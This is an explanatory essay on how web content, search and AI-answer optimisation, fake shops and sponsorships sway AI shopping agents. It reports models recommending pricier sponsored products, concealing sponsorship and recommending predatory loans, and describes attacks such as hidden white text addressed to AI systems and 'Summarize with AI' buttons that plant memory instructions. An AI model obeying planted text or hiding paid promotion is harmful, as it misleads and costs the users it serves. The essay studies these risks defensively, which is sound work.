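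One result suggests that the models were getting distracted. With the reminder in place, they followed the formula better on the shortest quarter of the transcripts than on the longest quarter in 10 of 12 comparisons. In the other two, the correlation was zero for both lengths. A typical shop page, with its menus, reviews and related products, gives an agent much more to read than a sponsor's message does.

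## Pages written to rank in search and in AI answers

Some of the text on a typical page is there mainly for search engines. The review page in the air-fryer errand repeats "best air fryer" because its owner hopes the phrase will improve the page's search ranking. People and agents read the page afterwards. An agent that sorted text into "meant for people" and "meant for models" wouldn't know how to classify the repeated phrase.

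That rarely matters for judging the page's claims. But agents decide what to read and believe partly from a page's rank, how many other sites agree with it and how expert it looks, and optimisers try to improve all three.

### Four practices

The term "search engine optimisation" covers both honest work, such as tidying up a page, and deception, such as inventing customers. In *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, a survey of 45 studies, Martinez (2026) proposes four tests for telling fair optimisation from manipulation. The page's facts must stay true, and readers must be able to verify its statistics, reviews and references. The page must not contain hidden commands to a model. It must also disclose its commercial purpose and not make up faults in its competitors.

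On the air-fryer errand, those tests suggest different responses to four practices:

| Practice | Example | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| Making a page clear and easy to find | The shop lists price, capacity and delivery date in a plain table | Read it like any other page |
| Padding a page to rank | The review page repeats "best air fryer" and opens with a history of frying | Discount the emphasis and the rank, but keep the facts |
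| Fabricating reviews or expertise | The review page credits its scores to a test kitchen that doesn't exist | Distrust what the page says about the products |
| Planting text to bias an AI's recommendation | White text tells AI systems to favour one brand | Give it no weight as an order, and doubt its author's recommendations |

Padding a page to rank higher mostly wastes the reader's time. It shows that the owner wants visitors, as nearly every site that sells something does, but it has no bearing on whether the page's product details, such as a fryer's capacity, are correct. Fabrication is much worse, because someone who invents a test kitchen probably made up the review scores too.

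Some planted text makes a claim rather than giving the agent an instruction. For example, a paragraph might call one fryer "the experts' favourite" in wording chosen because models tend to repeat it. The agent should ask who the experts are.

### How a page gets into an AI answer

An AI search tool first decides whether to search the web at all. In one set of tests that Martinez cites, ChatGPT didn't search in 57.8% of runs. If the tool does search, it retrieves a set of pages, ranks them and puts text from the top few into the model's input. The model then composes an answer and attaches citations to some of its sentences. A page has to get through every step, so Martinez writes its chance of a citation as a product:

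P(cited) = P(search) × P(retrieved, given a search) × P(cited, given retrieval)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tool searches half the time, retrieves a certain review page in 10% of those searches, and cites the page in 40% of the searches that retrieve it. The page then appears in 2% of answers. If the owner rewrites the page and the citation rate rises to 56%, the page appears in 2.8% of answers. But if the rewrite also makes the page harder to find, and the retrieval rate falls to 7%, the page appears in just under 2% of answers and the owner has gained nothing.

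*Understanding ChatGPT Citations* (2026) found that the set of pages ChatGPT considers varies substantially between responses, and that ChatGPT doesn't cite every page it retrieves. An agent that searches once may therefore miss a page that contradicts the one it read.

### What changes the model's answer

The term GEO comes from *GEO* (2023), by Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues. They collected 10,000 queries and kept 1,000 for testing. For each query, they gave GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model of the time, the top five Google results, and the model wrote an answer with citations. They then had a language model rewrite one of the five pages in one of nine ways, and compared the answers before and after.

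The main measure was the share of the answer's words that came with a citation to the page, with words further down the answer counting less. The five pages' shares add up to 100%.

| Change to the page | Average share |
|---|---|
| None | 19.3% |
| Added quotations | 27.2% |
| Added statistics | 25.2% |
| More fluent wording | 24.7% |
| Added citations | 24.6% |
| More authoritative tone | 21.3% |
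| More keywords from the query | 17.7% |

The rise from 19.3% to 27.2% is the main source of the popular claim that GEO can raise visibility by 40%. It applies to a page that is already in the model's input. It doesn't mean that 40% more people would see the page, and it doesn't guarantee a high rank in ChatGPT, though Martinez notes that people often present it as if it did.

The study also had no strong check on whether the additions were true. One rewrite added an unsourced claim of a "staggering 70% increase" in the use of robots, and the page's visibility rose by 65.5%.

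A model can quote a page without adopting its conclusion. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) tested more directly which conclusion a model adopts. They gathered real web pages that disagree on questions such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. They gave a model one paragraph arguing for "yes" and one for "no", told it to use only those texts, and recorded its answer.

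Adding scientific references or a more objective tone generally didn't make a paragraph more persuasive to models, and sometimes made it less so. Adding a sentence that said the text was about the question helped substantially, even though it added no evidence. Models' ratings of how convincing each paragraph was had little to do with which paragraphs swayed them, so an agent's own account of why it trusts a page may be a poor guide to what influenced it.

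Those models date from 2023. Later experiments, which Martinez summarises, suggest that simple recipes for GEO work less well than the early results implied:

- C-SEO Bench tested rewriting methods on about 1,900 queries. Only 3 of 54 combinations of method and subject area brought a significant improvement, and gains shrank as more pages used the same method.
- SAGEO Arena included the retrieval step, with 171,003 documents. Rewriting only the body of a page made the final answer about 6% *less* likely to cite it, apparently because the search step found the rewritten pages less often.
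- An experiment with 252,000 trials on six models compared 18 factors. What mattered most for which page a model cited first was how relevant the page was and how early it came in the input. Stating prices and recent dates helped, while formatting did little.

According to *Query Implied Generative Engine Optimization* (2026), the standard test in GEO research keeps the set of retrieved pages fixed, so most published gains reflect only the last factor in Martinez's product.

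Deliberate attacks have had larger effects. In tests published in 2025, planted text raised the rate at which commercial AI tools recommended a fictitious camera from 34.0% to 59.4%. The products have since changed.

If relevance and position largely determine what a model uses, even a page that uses no tricks can mislead an agent, because a page can answer the question directly and rank first in the results but still be wrong.

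### Are optimised pages less accurate?

The best-known study of optimised pages covers product reviews, where a shopping agent would encounter them. In *Is Google Getting Worse?*, Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2024) tracked the results of 7,392 product-review queries on Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo. They collected them every two weeks from October 2022 to September 2023, according to Search Engine Land's *New research study asks if Google Search is getting worse*.

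Higher-ranked pages were on average more optimised, carried more affiliate marketing and showed signs of lower text quality. The researchers add that only a small portion of product reviews on the web use affiliate marketing, but most of the search results did (reprinted by the research blog beSpacific). Google's updates improved the results for a while, but then the results got worse again. A Google spokesperson told Fortune (2024) that the study was narrowly focused on product reviews and didn't reflect the overall quality of Google's search.

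An agent that relies on search therefore sees a skewed sample of reviews. It can't correct for this by throwing out every page with affiliate links, because that would remove most of the search results.

None of this shows that optimised pages get more facts wrong. Bevendorff and colleagues looked at the quality of the text, and a repetitive review can still give the right wattage. Optimisation doesn't necessarily make answers worse either, and some researchers want to reward optimisation that improves them. *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (2025) scores rewriting methods on both how useful the resulting answer is and how visible the page becomes.

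Heavy optimisation is a weak reason to doubt a page's facts and a better reason to ignore its rank. If the page earns commissions on the ten fryers it lists, that is a good reason to doubt their order.

### Fake shops and invented companies

Fraudulent shops also appear in AI answers. Podqi, a firm that monitors intellectual property infringement, asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity about roughly 151 brands, including where to buy them and what their regional websites were. The Russian news report *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины* (Antipov, 2026) gives the total as 6,795 answers.

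*AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Perplexity showed risky sites in 15% of its answers, ChatGPT in 8% and Gemini in 4%. These sites impersonated real retailers, posed as ones that had closed, or sold knock-offs. Of the answers that showed a risky site, 57% recommended shopping there, 34% made no comment on it and 9% warned against it.

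Focal News' *AI Shopping Bots Can Be Fooled by Fake Online Stores* (2026) gives a higher figure from Podqi, more than 18% of answers, probably because it also counts invalid websites. In one of these answers, Perplexity sent people looking for Stussy clothing to a site with "us-" before the brand's name in its address. Perplexity called the site official and "the best starting point for guaranteed authentic items".

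Smaller brands and questions about regional websites caused the most problems. A small brand probably has fewer genuine pages to compete with a fake one, and a scammer can plausibly explain an unfamiliar address by calling the page a regional site.

Netcraft's *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries* describes a test in which the security company asked four AI tools about the login pages of large banks and retailers and found malicious links in 1.7% of the answers. In 2025, scammers got fake customer service numbers into answers from Google's and OpenAI's systems, and people who trusted them lost money, according to the OECD's *Google AI Overviews Reduce Publisher Traffic and Enable Fraud* (2025).

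These cases don't show how the fraudulent pages got into the answers. Some owners may have optimised their pages for AI, while others may have copied a real shop so closely that the copy was just as relevant to the question. TechSpot reports that after ChatGPT directed people to cloned retail sites, OpenAI said it had removed them from its search index, but removal helps only after someone has noticed that a site is fake.

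In a controlled test, the marketing agency Fractl put a made-up company among five real competitors in simulated search results. Six of nine models recommended it in 94% to 100% of runs, according to ConsumerAffairs (2026). Two others recommended it less often or added caveats. Claude Fable 5, the newest model in the test, was the only one that consistently said it couldn't verify the company and explained why it was leaving the company out.

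Ahrefs, a company that sells SEO tools, describes a similar test in *I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment. Every Marketer Should See the Results*. The company invented a brand, gave it an official page of questions and answers, and published false stories about it elsewhere. For some models, a fake "investigation" on the blogging site Medium outweighed the official page. ChatGPT mostly cited the official page. Claude kept replying that the brand didn't exist. This was true, but the same reply about a real new company would have been useless to its customers.

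### A button that writes in the user's name

Microsoft (2026) reported a practice it calls AI recommendation poisoning. Some websites have a "Summarize with AI" button that opens the visitor's AI assistant with a request already filled in. The request asks for a summary, but it also tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Many assistants keep memories between conversations, so an assistant that saves this instruction may favour the company weeks later, when the user has forgotten about the button.

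Over 60 days, Microsoft found 50 different requests of this kind in links people had received by email. They came from 31 companies in fields including health, finance and law, and one involved a security vendor. Free tools make such buttons easy to add. Microsoft likens the practice to "SEO poisoning", in which people manipulate search results to push a page higher.

The text is plainly an order, but the usual rule about web pages may not cover it, because the assistant receives it first as part of the user's own message and later as one of the user's saved preferences. The user clicked the button but agreed only to a summary. An assistant could ask the user before saving any lasting instruction about whom to trust. Microsoft advises users to look through their assistant's memories and delete any they don't recognise.

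It is unclear how often this practice works. Microsoft says the practice's effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases Microsoft could no longer reproduce behaviour people had reported earlier.

All 31 companies were real businesses, not scammers, so text written for machines may not be a reliable sign of a bad site. If ordinary marketing departments adopt these buttons, an agent will learn less and less from them about the quality of a company's products. A button will still show that the company wants a reputation it hasn't earned, so an agent should disregard the company's claims to be an authority.

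Microsoft also points out that many of these websites have comment sections, and that an assistant which has learned to treat a whole site as authoritative may trust whatever strangers write there.

### When optimisers supply the signs of trust

An agent that knows nothing about air fryers has to judge a page by indirect signs, such as whether it ranks highly, whether other sites say the same and whether its author looks like an expert. But the page's owner may have optimised it to rank, paid for the other articles and invented the expert. The agent would then be treating the owner's own work as independent support for the owner's claims.

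Repetition is the most tempting of these signs to trust, because agreement between independent sources is good evidence. An agent should therefore count the independent sources of a claim, not the pages that repeat it. If ten laboratories tested a fryer and all liked it, it is probably good, but ten websites that copied one press release give the agent only one source, the company selling the fryer.

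AI-written pages make it harder to count independent sources, since they may repeat each other's mistakes. In one audit that Martinez cites, a detector labelled about 16% of 19,154 web pages as AI-generated.

Models don't always repeat a false story just because many pages carry it. Networks of pro-Kremlin websites publish false stories in bulk, but when NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) put 30 questions based on Chinese, Iranian and Russian falsehoods to popular chatbots and search engines, the chatbots did "surprisingly well".

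By contrast, Landymore recounts how a BBC journalist easily got ChatGPT to tell people that he was a champion hot-dog eater. Part of the difference may be that fact-checkers rebut propaganda, whereas nobody had a reason to rebut the hot-dog story. Most false claims about kitchen appliances are more like the hot-dog story.

A sign is harder to fake when someone other than the site's owner controls it, or when faking it costs about as much as earning it. By that standard, some common signs compare as follows:

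| Sign | How hard it is to fake |
|---|---|
| Logos, product photos and author biographies | Easy, because the owner can copy or invent them |
| Reviews on the shop's own pages | Easy, because the shop decides what appears |
| A phone number or street address | Easy to display, but harder to match to an independent record |
| A high rank or a mention in an AI answer | Harder, but many people optimise for it full-time |
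| Years of mentions by people with nothing to sell | Hard, because the owner would need many outsiders and a long time |
| A fact the agent can check, such as the total at checkout | Very hard, if the agent actually checks it |

Fake shops already copy the easy signs of legitimacy. By mid-November 2026, Spokeo, a data company, had found 65 shops imitating 60 brands, including their logos, pictures and product descriptions. Spokeo's warning signs, as listed by Focal News, include a slightly wrong web address, prices that seem too good to be true, and complaints on ScamAdviser or with the Better Business Bureau, neither of which the shop controls. Tom's Guide also advises caution about a retailer that has supposedly traded for years but hardly appears outside its own website.

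An agent looking for Stussy's website can also get the address from old news coverage or a company record instead of accepting the first search result presented as official. If it reads a claim in an AI summary, it can open the source page. Martinez cites a study of Google's AI summaries in which about 11% of 98,020 separate claims lacked sufficient support.

Honest newcomers also lack the signs that are harder to fake. A shop that opened last month may sell good fryers, but it can't have years of outside mentions. Agents will often deal with little-known companies, since a second Fractl study, covering 11,573 AI answers, found that 85% of recommendations went to brands outside the top five in their industry. A missing track record is a reason for the agent to check other evidence, such as the company's registration or a payment method that allows refunds, before it decides that the shop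 is fake.

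## Commercial interests of sites and agent makers

A new shop that sells good air fryers loses a sale when an agent mistakes it for a fake one, and it will probably never find out why. A shop that posts a false stock notice makes more sales if agents believe it. Both want agents to trust them, so neither is a good judge of how much trust it deserves. The companies that make agents also have money at stake, and they use training and instructions to set how suspicious agents are.

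### Who pays for a mistake

Suppose an agent maker earns a commission on every purchase, whichever shop makes the sale. If its agent trusts a shop it shouldn't, the user overpays and the shop profits, but the agent maker still collects its commission. If the agent turns down an honest shop and buys elsewhere, the honest shop loses the sale, but the agent maker still gets paid. The agent maker misses out on a commission only when the agent buys nothing, so it has a reason to want purchases completed but little reason to care which shop deserved the order.

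Agent makers have more reason to prevent outright fraud, because a user who pays a fake shop may stop using the agent or demand the money back. But in October 2026, JPMorgan Chase's finance chief, Jeremy Barnum, warned that customers who give agents their login details may be liable for what the agents do, according to InternetUA's *Обмеження та заборони. Сайти блокують ШІ-агентів через ризики для безпеки та бізнесу* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. If users bear the losses, agent makers have less reason to prevent them, though their reputations would still suffer.

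### How agent makers earn money

*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI has started putting adverts in ChatGPT. An advert can appear beside an answer without changing it, just as a magazine can carry an advert for a car it has reviewed badly.

A commission on sales gives the company a direct interest in what the user buys. It is hard to tell how much money agents bring in this way. State of AI's *Agentic commerce*, an undated forecast, describes purchases in ChatGPT as limited to single items and reports that retailers have yet to publish hard figures on sales that agents complete.

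With paid placement, a seller pays to appear in the recommendation itself. State of AI treats this as something companies have yet to sell at scale.

Some retailers build their own agents. MIT IDE's *AI Agents Want to Shop for You* describes research that compares these agents to rented bowling shoes, which suit the place that lends them but don't belong to the customer. The retailer has an incentive to design the agent in its own favour. An agent that the customer brings doesn't have that conflict of interest, although its maker may have others.

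An agent that earns commissions gives its user the same reason for doubt as the review page on the air-fryer errand.

### When a company asks its model to sell

Wu, Liu and colleagues tested what models do when a user's interests conflict with a company's. They combined US advertising rules with the philosopher Paul Grice's four rules for cooperative conversation, which roughly require a speaker to be truthful, informative, relevant and clear. From these they derived seven situations in which a model could break a rule to benefit a sponsor.

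Most of the tests involved booking flights. The model had instructions to prioritise certain airlines, which paid the booking company a commission, but it was free to do otherwise. The sponsored flights were much more expensive, and the researchers chose the sponsors at random so that a model's bias towards a particular airline wouldn't distort the results. They ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning level and type of user.

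| Situation | What favours the company | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Two equal products, one sponsored and dearer | Recommending the dearer one | 18 of 23 models did so more than half the time |
| The user has already chosen an unsponsored seller | Bringing up a sponsored one | GPT-5.1 did so 88% of the time |
| The model describes both products | Lying about or overpraising the sponsored one | No false facts found, but Grok 4.1 Fast praised the sponsored one more about 95% of the time |
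| The user might hesitate if they knew about the sponsorship | Keeping quiet about it | 65% on average |
| The sponsored product has a flaw, here its price | Hiding the flaw | 21% on average |
| The model can do the task itself | Promoting a sponsored service anyway | Gemini 3 Pro did so 31% of the time |
| The sponsored service would harm the user | Recommending it | GPT-5.1 recommended predatory loans 71% of the time |

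When they had to choose between the two flights, Grok 4.1 Fast recommended the more expensive sponsored one 83% of the time, GPT-5.1 50%, Gemini 3 Pro 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus 28%. Claude was therefore among the models that favoured users most. Yet when it brought up a sponsored flight the user hadn't asked about, 98% of the time it left out the sponsorship, which the user would need to know about to judge the advice.

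Wu and colleagues also varied the commission and the user's wealth. They modelled the agent's preference for a product as:

U(agent) = β × U(user) + γ × U(company)

Here β is how much weight the model gives to the user's benefit and γ is how much it gives to the company's. This closely resembles the earlier formula for a speaker who may be selfish or benevolent, except that the speaker is now the agent itself. The user's benefit falls as the price rises relative to the user's wealth, while the company's rises with its commission. The chance of recommending the sponsored flight is then:

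P(sponsored) = σ(α + β × (c₁ − c₂) / w + γ × r × c₂)

In this formula, c₁ is the cheaper fare, c₂ is the sponsored fare, w is the user's wealth and r is the commission rate. The function σ turns the total into a probability, and α is the model's leaning toward the sponsor, whatever the amounts.

That general leaning was moderate to high in almost all the models. Most also took the cost to the user into account, but they responded less consistently to the size of the commission. This suggests that the models favoured sponsors mainly because the instructions asked them to, rather than to earn the company as much as possible, although some recommended the sponsor so often that a larger commission could hardly have raised the rate. A sponsor might then get most of the benefit by paying for a mention in the instructions, even at a low commission.

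One remedy is to instruct the model to serve only the customer, which worked for some models. But even with this instruction, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended the sponsored flight more often in most conditions, often over 90% of the time.

These results don't show that ChatGPT's adverts affect its advice, because the researchers wrote the instructions themselves and newer models have since come out. It also isn't always wrong for a model to promote a company's products. The business that deploys a model is one of its principals, and a shop assistant may reasonably show customers the shop's own brand first. Hiding that a promotion was paid for is harder to defend. The FTC can treat a ranking as deceptive if it looks objective but conceals that sellers paid for their positions.

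### What sways agents in test markets

Sellers can also try to win over an agent without paying its maker. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock shop and randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings and badges. This let them measure what each change did by itself. For a product that an agent would otherwise choose 10% of the time, the chance became:

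| Change | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" tag | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Rating 0.1 higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| "Overall Pick" badge | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |

A scarcity tag had no clear effect on two of the models and made the third slightly less likely to choose the product. "Overall Pick", a badge the platform awards, had a much stronger positive effect on all three. The agents discounted claims that obviously served the seller and trusted the platform's endorsement, which is sensible only if the platform awards the badge on merit.

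Allouah and colleagues found that the "Sponsored" tag put agents off when the product's position was held fixed. This is compatible with Li and colleagues' finding that sponsored placement attracted agents in their marketplaces, because a paid slot comes with a better position as well as a tag, and position strongly affected agents' choices. For Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, moving a product from the second row to the first offset roughly a doubling of its price. Telling the agents to ignore position hardly reduced this effect.

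Honest sellers can also get buying agents to choose their products more often. The researchers had a second AI model rewrite one product's description without inventing any features. The product's market share rose by an average of 3 to 6 percentage points, depending on the buying agent. Most rewrites made no significant difference, but one phone case gained 23.6 points.

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), from Microsoft, simulates a market in which customers' agents look for a restaurant or a building contractor, ask questions and pay, while businesses' agents answer and make offers. Some businesses put invented awards, made-up reviews or warnings about food poisoning at rival restaurants into their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune to these tactics. GPT-4o and two smaller open models paid the manipulative businesses more often.

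The stronger models still had a serious weakness. They accepted the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market. The paper reports a 10- to 30-fold advantage for being first, although for GPT-4.1 in one market it was only about 4.5-fold. This habit does no harm when the offers are equal, but a slower business with a better offer would rarely be chosen. Making the models more suspicious would not fix this, because the first offer may be honest.

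### Small sellers

An agent that is unsure whom to trust can fall back on well-known sellers with many reviews. In the mock shop, doubling a product's reviews offset a 19% higher price for Claude Sonnet 4. If that held over a wide range of review counts, a fryer with 50 reviews would have to cost about $37 to compete with an identical $89 one with 1,600 reviews. A newcomer couldn't survive on that price, though a dishonest one could buy fake reviews instead.

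Allouah and colleagues also found that agents often concentrated their purchases on a few products and never bought some of the others. An update to the model could drastically change which products they bought. Agents could therefore stop buying from a small shop overnight, even if the shop had changed nothing on its site.

Agents don't always prefer big brands. In the Fractl study mentioned earlier, most AI recommendations went to brands outside the top five in their industry. But an agent that recommends a small brand may still not buy from an unfamiliar shop. Small sellers are most at risk at the payment stage, where an agent maker that fears blame for fraud might allow only a list of approved shops. Such a list would benefit large retailers even if nobody intended to favour them.

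### Shops that turn agents away

Some large retailers don't want outside agents on their sites. Amazon sued Perplexity over Comet, the AI browser that bought a watch from a fake Walmart store in the test described earlier. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), Amazon alleged that Comet's assistant shopped in customers' accounts without identifying itself as an AI agent and broke the site's terms. In March 2026, a district court barred the assistant from Amazon accounts, reasoning that the customers' permission wasn't enough without Amazon's.

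The Ninth Circuit, an appeals court, lifted that ban on 4 August. Rijo (2026) explains in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* that the decision depended on how Comet works. The browser on the user's computer requests the page from Amazon. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions but never contact Amazon's servers. US hacking law applies to a person who accesses a computer without authorisation. The court held that the assistant is a tool, so the person accessing Amazon is the user. It added that a ban "would impair consumer choice", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026).

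The court left the ruling in place on 10 September, but the ruling covers only hacking law, so Amazon can still rely on its terms of use. On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*. The case was still unresolved in early November.

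Amazon has also blocked Meta's assistant, Muse, objecting that it doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says that Muse can use passwords without seeing them. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents too. Amazon's own Buy for Me feature buys other brands' products from their websites.

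Shopify, by contrast, welcomed Muse, as Goswami (2026) reports in *Retailers are picking sides on AI shopping agents*. eBay's rules forbid agents that place orders without human review, and the company has also started blocking some agents from browsing. *eBay restricts third-party AI agents, including Meta's Muse* (Apetrei, 2026) reports that when eBay blocked Muse, it sometimes sent users to other sites that had copied eBay's listings. A site that copies listings is probably a less trustworthy source than eBay, so an agent that can't reach the original should tell its user before offering a substitute.

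The lawsuit is about keeping agents out, not deceiving them. But if the user is the visitor, as the Ninth Circuit held, a shop that shows the user's agent a false price is arguably deceiving a customer, and ordinary consumer law should apply.

In *Agents vs ecommerce*, Cory Doctorow (2026) argues that conflict between shops and shopping agents was inevitable. He says an agent can compare offers only if shops make their prices and terms easy for software to read, and many shops profit from making them hard to read. Some set different prices for different people based on data about them, and others add fees late in the checkout. Both practices work better when offers are hard to compare, so Doctorow expects these shops to keep agents out.

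One of Amazon's complaints fits this account. The company told Business Insider that agents bypass the personalisation on its shopping pages. But Amazon says this hurts customers, because the products they see don't reflect their history. Personalised recommendations also don't have to involve personalised prices. Doctorow accepts that shops have some better reasons to object to agents. For example, shoppers can use agents to keep renewing a temporary hold on a used item so that nobody else can buy it.

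Doctorow makes the much stronger claim that opaque pricing and related practices account for *all* the growth in profitability at the largest firms, but his essay gives no figures for it. The argument also applies poorly to a shop with low prices and few visitors, which would benefit if agents compared it with Amazon. It is probably most accurate about large retailers whose customers come to them directly. According to State of AI, these retailers must choose between giving up their relationship with the customer by admitting agents and giving up the sale by refusing them.

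### Will manipulation stop paying?

Manipulation may become unprofitable once agents distrust it. Sperber's argument that speakers are honest because listeners are vigilant supports this possibility, as does the evidence that scarcity tags did not help sellers in the mock shop.

Whether a shop loses money by manipulating people depends on how agents act on their distrust. In a hypothetical example, a shop has 9,000 human visitors and 1,000 agent visitors, and 3% of each group buys. A fake countdown clock raises the human rate to 3.3%, which adds 27 sales. If the agents disbelieve the clock but still buy, the shop keeps all 27. If they refuse to deal with the shop, it loses 30 sales, three more than the clock added.

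But leaving the site may not be in the user's interest. The fryer could still be the best one under $100, in which case leaving hurts the user and mostly benefits other shoppers. A user might choose to leave anyway, but an agent shouldn't do so without asking.

Agents also need to make up a large enough share of a shop's customers. In this example, the clock stops being profitable when about 9% of visitors are agents that leave. Under a quarter of adults trust AI to handle a transaction, so agents may fall short of such a share at many shops. And sellers can switch to methods that still work on agents, such as buying a better position or replying first.

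The competing prediction is that sites will show agents and people different pages. The shop could then keep its clock for people and give agents a plain page. A separate page isn't necessarily deceptive. Some shops may send agents a simple list of products and prices, which could spare them the pop-ups and pre-ticked boxes. But a list would not make their choices neutral. When Allouah and colleagues replaced the mock shop's pages with a text-only list, rank and badges still swayed the agents.

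The evidence for this prediction is mostly that a site that can recognise an agent well enough to block it can also show it different content. But recognition is unreliable. Comet runs on the user's computer and behaves like any other browser. Parvez (2026), in *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web*, notes that sites may also block agents they mistake for software that copies websites.

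If agents identified themselves, as Amazon demands, sites could easily recognize them. That would help honest shops manage automated traffic, but it would also let dishonest shops prepare a special page for agents. An agent could guard against this by checking that the price at checkout matches the one it used when comparing shops, and by occasionally comparing the page it gets with the one an ordinary visitor sees.

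Both predictions could come true. Shops might remove their fake countdown clocks only from the pages that agents read. Agents' distrust would then protect the people who use agents but no one else.

### Who decides what the agent distrusts

Suppose a company sells placement to shops and also decides which shops its agent warns users about. The agent has been warning users that one shop's countdown clock is fake. The shop buys a placement, and the warnings stop. The company may have relaxed its standards for a paying customer, or it may have found that the clock was accurate, and outsiders can't tell which. A company could also use the prospect of a warning to sell placements.

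The company does have a reason to behave well, since users may leave an agent that gives bad advice. But that reason applies only to mistakes that users notice. Someone who pays $97 for a fryer won't know that the agent silently rejected an honest shop selling it for $89.

Disclosure would help with part of this. If a recommendation came with a note that the seller had paid for it, the user could discount it, as people did with the referral bonuses in Oktar and colleagues' experiments. Because models often left out sponsorship, the company shouldn't rely on the model to add the note, but the software around the model could add it to every paid recommendation. To reveal what the agent left out, the company could also list the shops it had rejected, give its reasons, and let those shops appeal.

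An outside auditor could test the agent directly instead of relying on the company to disclose its sponsors honestly. The auditor could run the same errands many times and choose at random which shop counted as a sponsor, as Wu, Liu and colleagues did with airlines. If the agent warned about a fake countdown clock in 40% of runs when the shop was unsponsored and 25% when it was sponsored (invented numbers), the sponsorship would have made the agent more lenient.

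Allouah and colleagues similarly propose that developers or evaluators publish a profile of each agent showing how strongly it responds to position, price, ratings and badges. They would need to update the profile with every new version of the model, because an update can change what the agent buys.

An auditor would have to test the finished product, not just the model inside it. In the flight experiments, the favouritism came from a request in the instructions, which customers normally don't see. The auditor would also need to see the company's contracts with sellers to know which sponsorships to test.

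## When distrust costs more than it saves

An auditor who finds that an agent warned about a countdown clock in 40% of runs still has to judge whether that was too often. That depends on how much the agent's mistakes harm its user. Believing a false stock notice may do no harm if the user was going to buy the fryer anyway, but if the agent rejects the only shop that can deliver in time for a birthday, it may spoil the day.

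### A threshold for refusing

Let p be the chance that a site is unsound, meaning that it would let the user down on the matter at hand. T is what the user loses if the agent trusts an unsound site, and R is what the user loses if the agent refuses a sound one. On average, trusting the site costs p × T and refusing it costs (1 − p) × R. Refusing is the cheaper choice when:

p > R / (R + T)

The agent should accept very little risk when wrongly trusting a website would do much more harm than wrongly refusing it, and a good deal of risk when the reverse is true.

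Suppose an agent is about to pay an unfamiliar shop $200 for a coffee machine (the amounts here are invented). If the shop is unsound, the user loses the $200. If the shop is sound and the agent refuses, the user pays $10 more elsewhere. The agent should therefore refuse if the probability that the shop is unsound is above 10/210, or about 5%. Now suppose the user only wants the shop's opening hours. The shop is on the user's way home, so if the hours are wrong, the detour costs only $2. If the hours are right and the agent withholds them, the user misses a visit worth $5. The agent should therefore withhold the hours only if the probability that they are wrong is above 5/7, or about 71%.

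In an earlier example, a dark pattern raised the chance that a site was unreliable to 15%, and hidden text for AI systems raised it to 85%. At those two risks, the average costs are:

| Decision | Risk | Trust the site | Refuse | Check first, for $3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay $200 | 15% | $30.00 | $8.50 | $3.00 |
| Pay $200 | 85% | $170.00 | $1.50 | $3.00 |
| Use the opening hours | 15% | $0.30 | $4.25 | $3.00 |
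| Use the opening hours | 85% | $1.70 | $0.75 | $3.00 |

At 15%, the agent shouldn't simply pay, but it can use the hours. At 85%, it should do neither.

The last column assumes the agent can find out for certain whether the site is sound, using $3 worth of time and effort. For the payment at 15% risk, checking costs less than either trusting or refusing, and it remains the best choice at any risk between 1.5% and 70%. Below that range the agent does better to pay without checking, and above it the agent does better to go elsewhere. A $3 check on the opening hours is never worthwhile, because getting them wrong would cost only $2.

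Real checks make mistakes, but a fairly good one is still worth having. *ReDence* (Kaur, Horáček and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that investigates suspected scam sites. In its main test, the tool missed 31 of 1,551 scam sites and wrongly flagged 47 of 1,500 honest ones. With those error rates, a $3 check on the payment with a 15% chance of a scam would cost about $3.87 on average, less than half the cost of refusing.

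The tool took a median of 44 seconds per site. On one page, which offered a free backpack in the name of a sports retailer, it set the countdown to five seconds, and the clock restarted while the offer stayed open. It clicked on the names of people who said they had received their backpacks, but they led nowhere. Then it filled in the survey with invented details until the page asked for a credit card. A restarting clock wouldn't have proved fraud by itself, but the test was quick and helped the tool decide what to check next.

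The table uses the same p for both decisions to show that the costs alone can change the answer. In practice, p would usually be lower for the hours than for the payment.

### What changes the costs

**Reversibility** mostly affects T. If the user's card company would refund all but $20 of a bad purchase, the threshold for the payment rises from 5% to 33%, so the agent could go ahead at a 15% risk. A bank transfer to a stranger is much harder to recover, and nobody can take back a passport scan once a site has it.

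Agents don't seem to weigh this well. In *ScamWorld*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 363 reported scam websites, and 53 legitimate ones for comparison, and sent agents running on six recent models to do ordinary tasks on them. The agents went through with 28% of the scams that asked for a payment, but only 2% of those that asked for passwords, card details or access to a cryptocurrency wallet. Even when the money went to a private individual, they paid 22% of the time. Telling three of the models that their payments were real and irreversible lowered the scams' success rate by just one percentage point.

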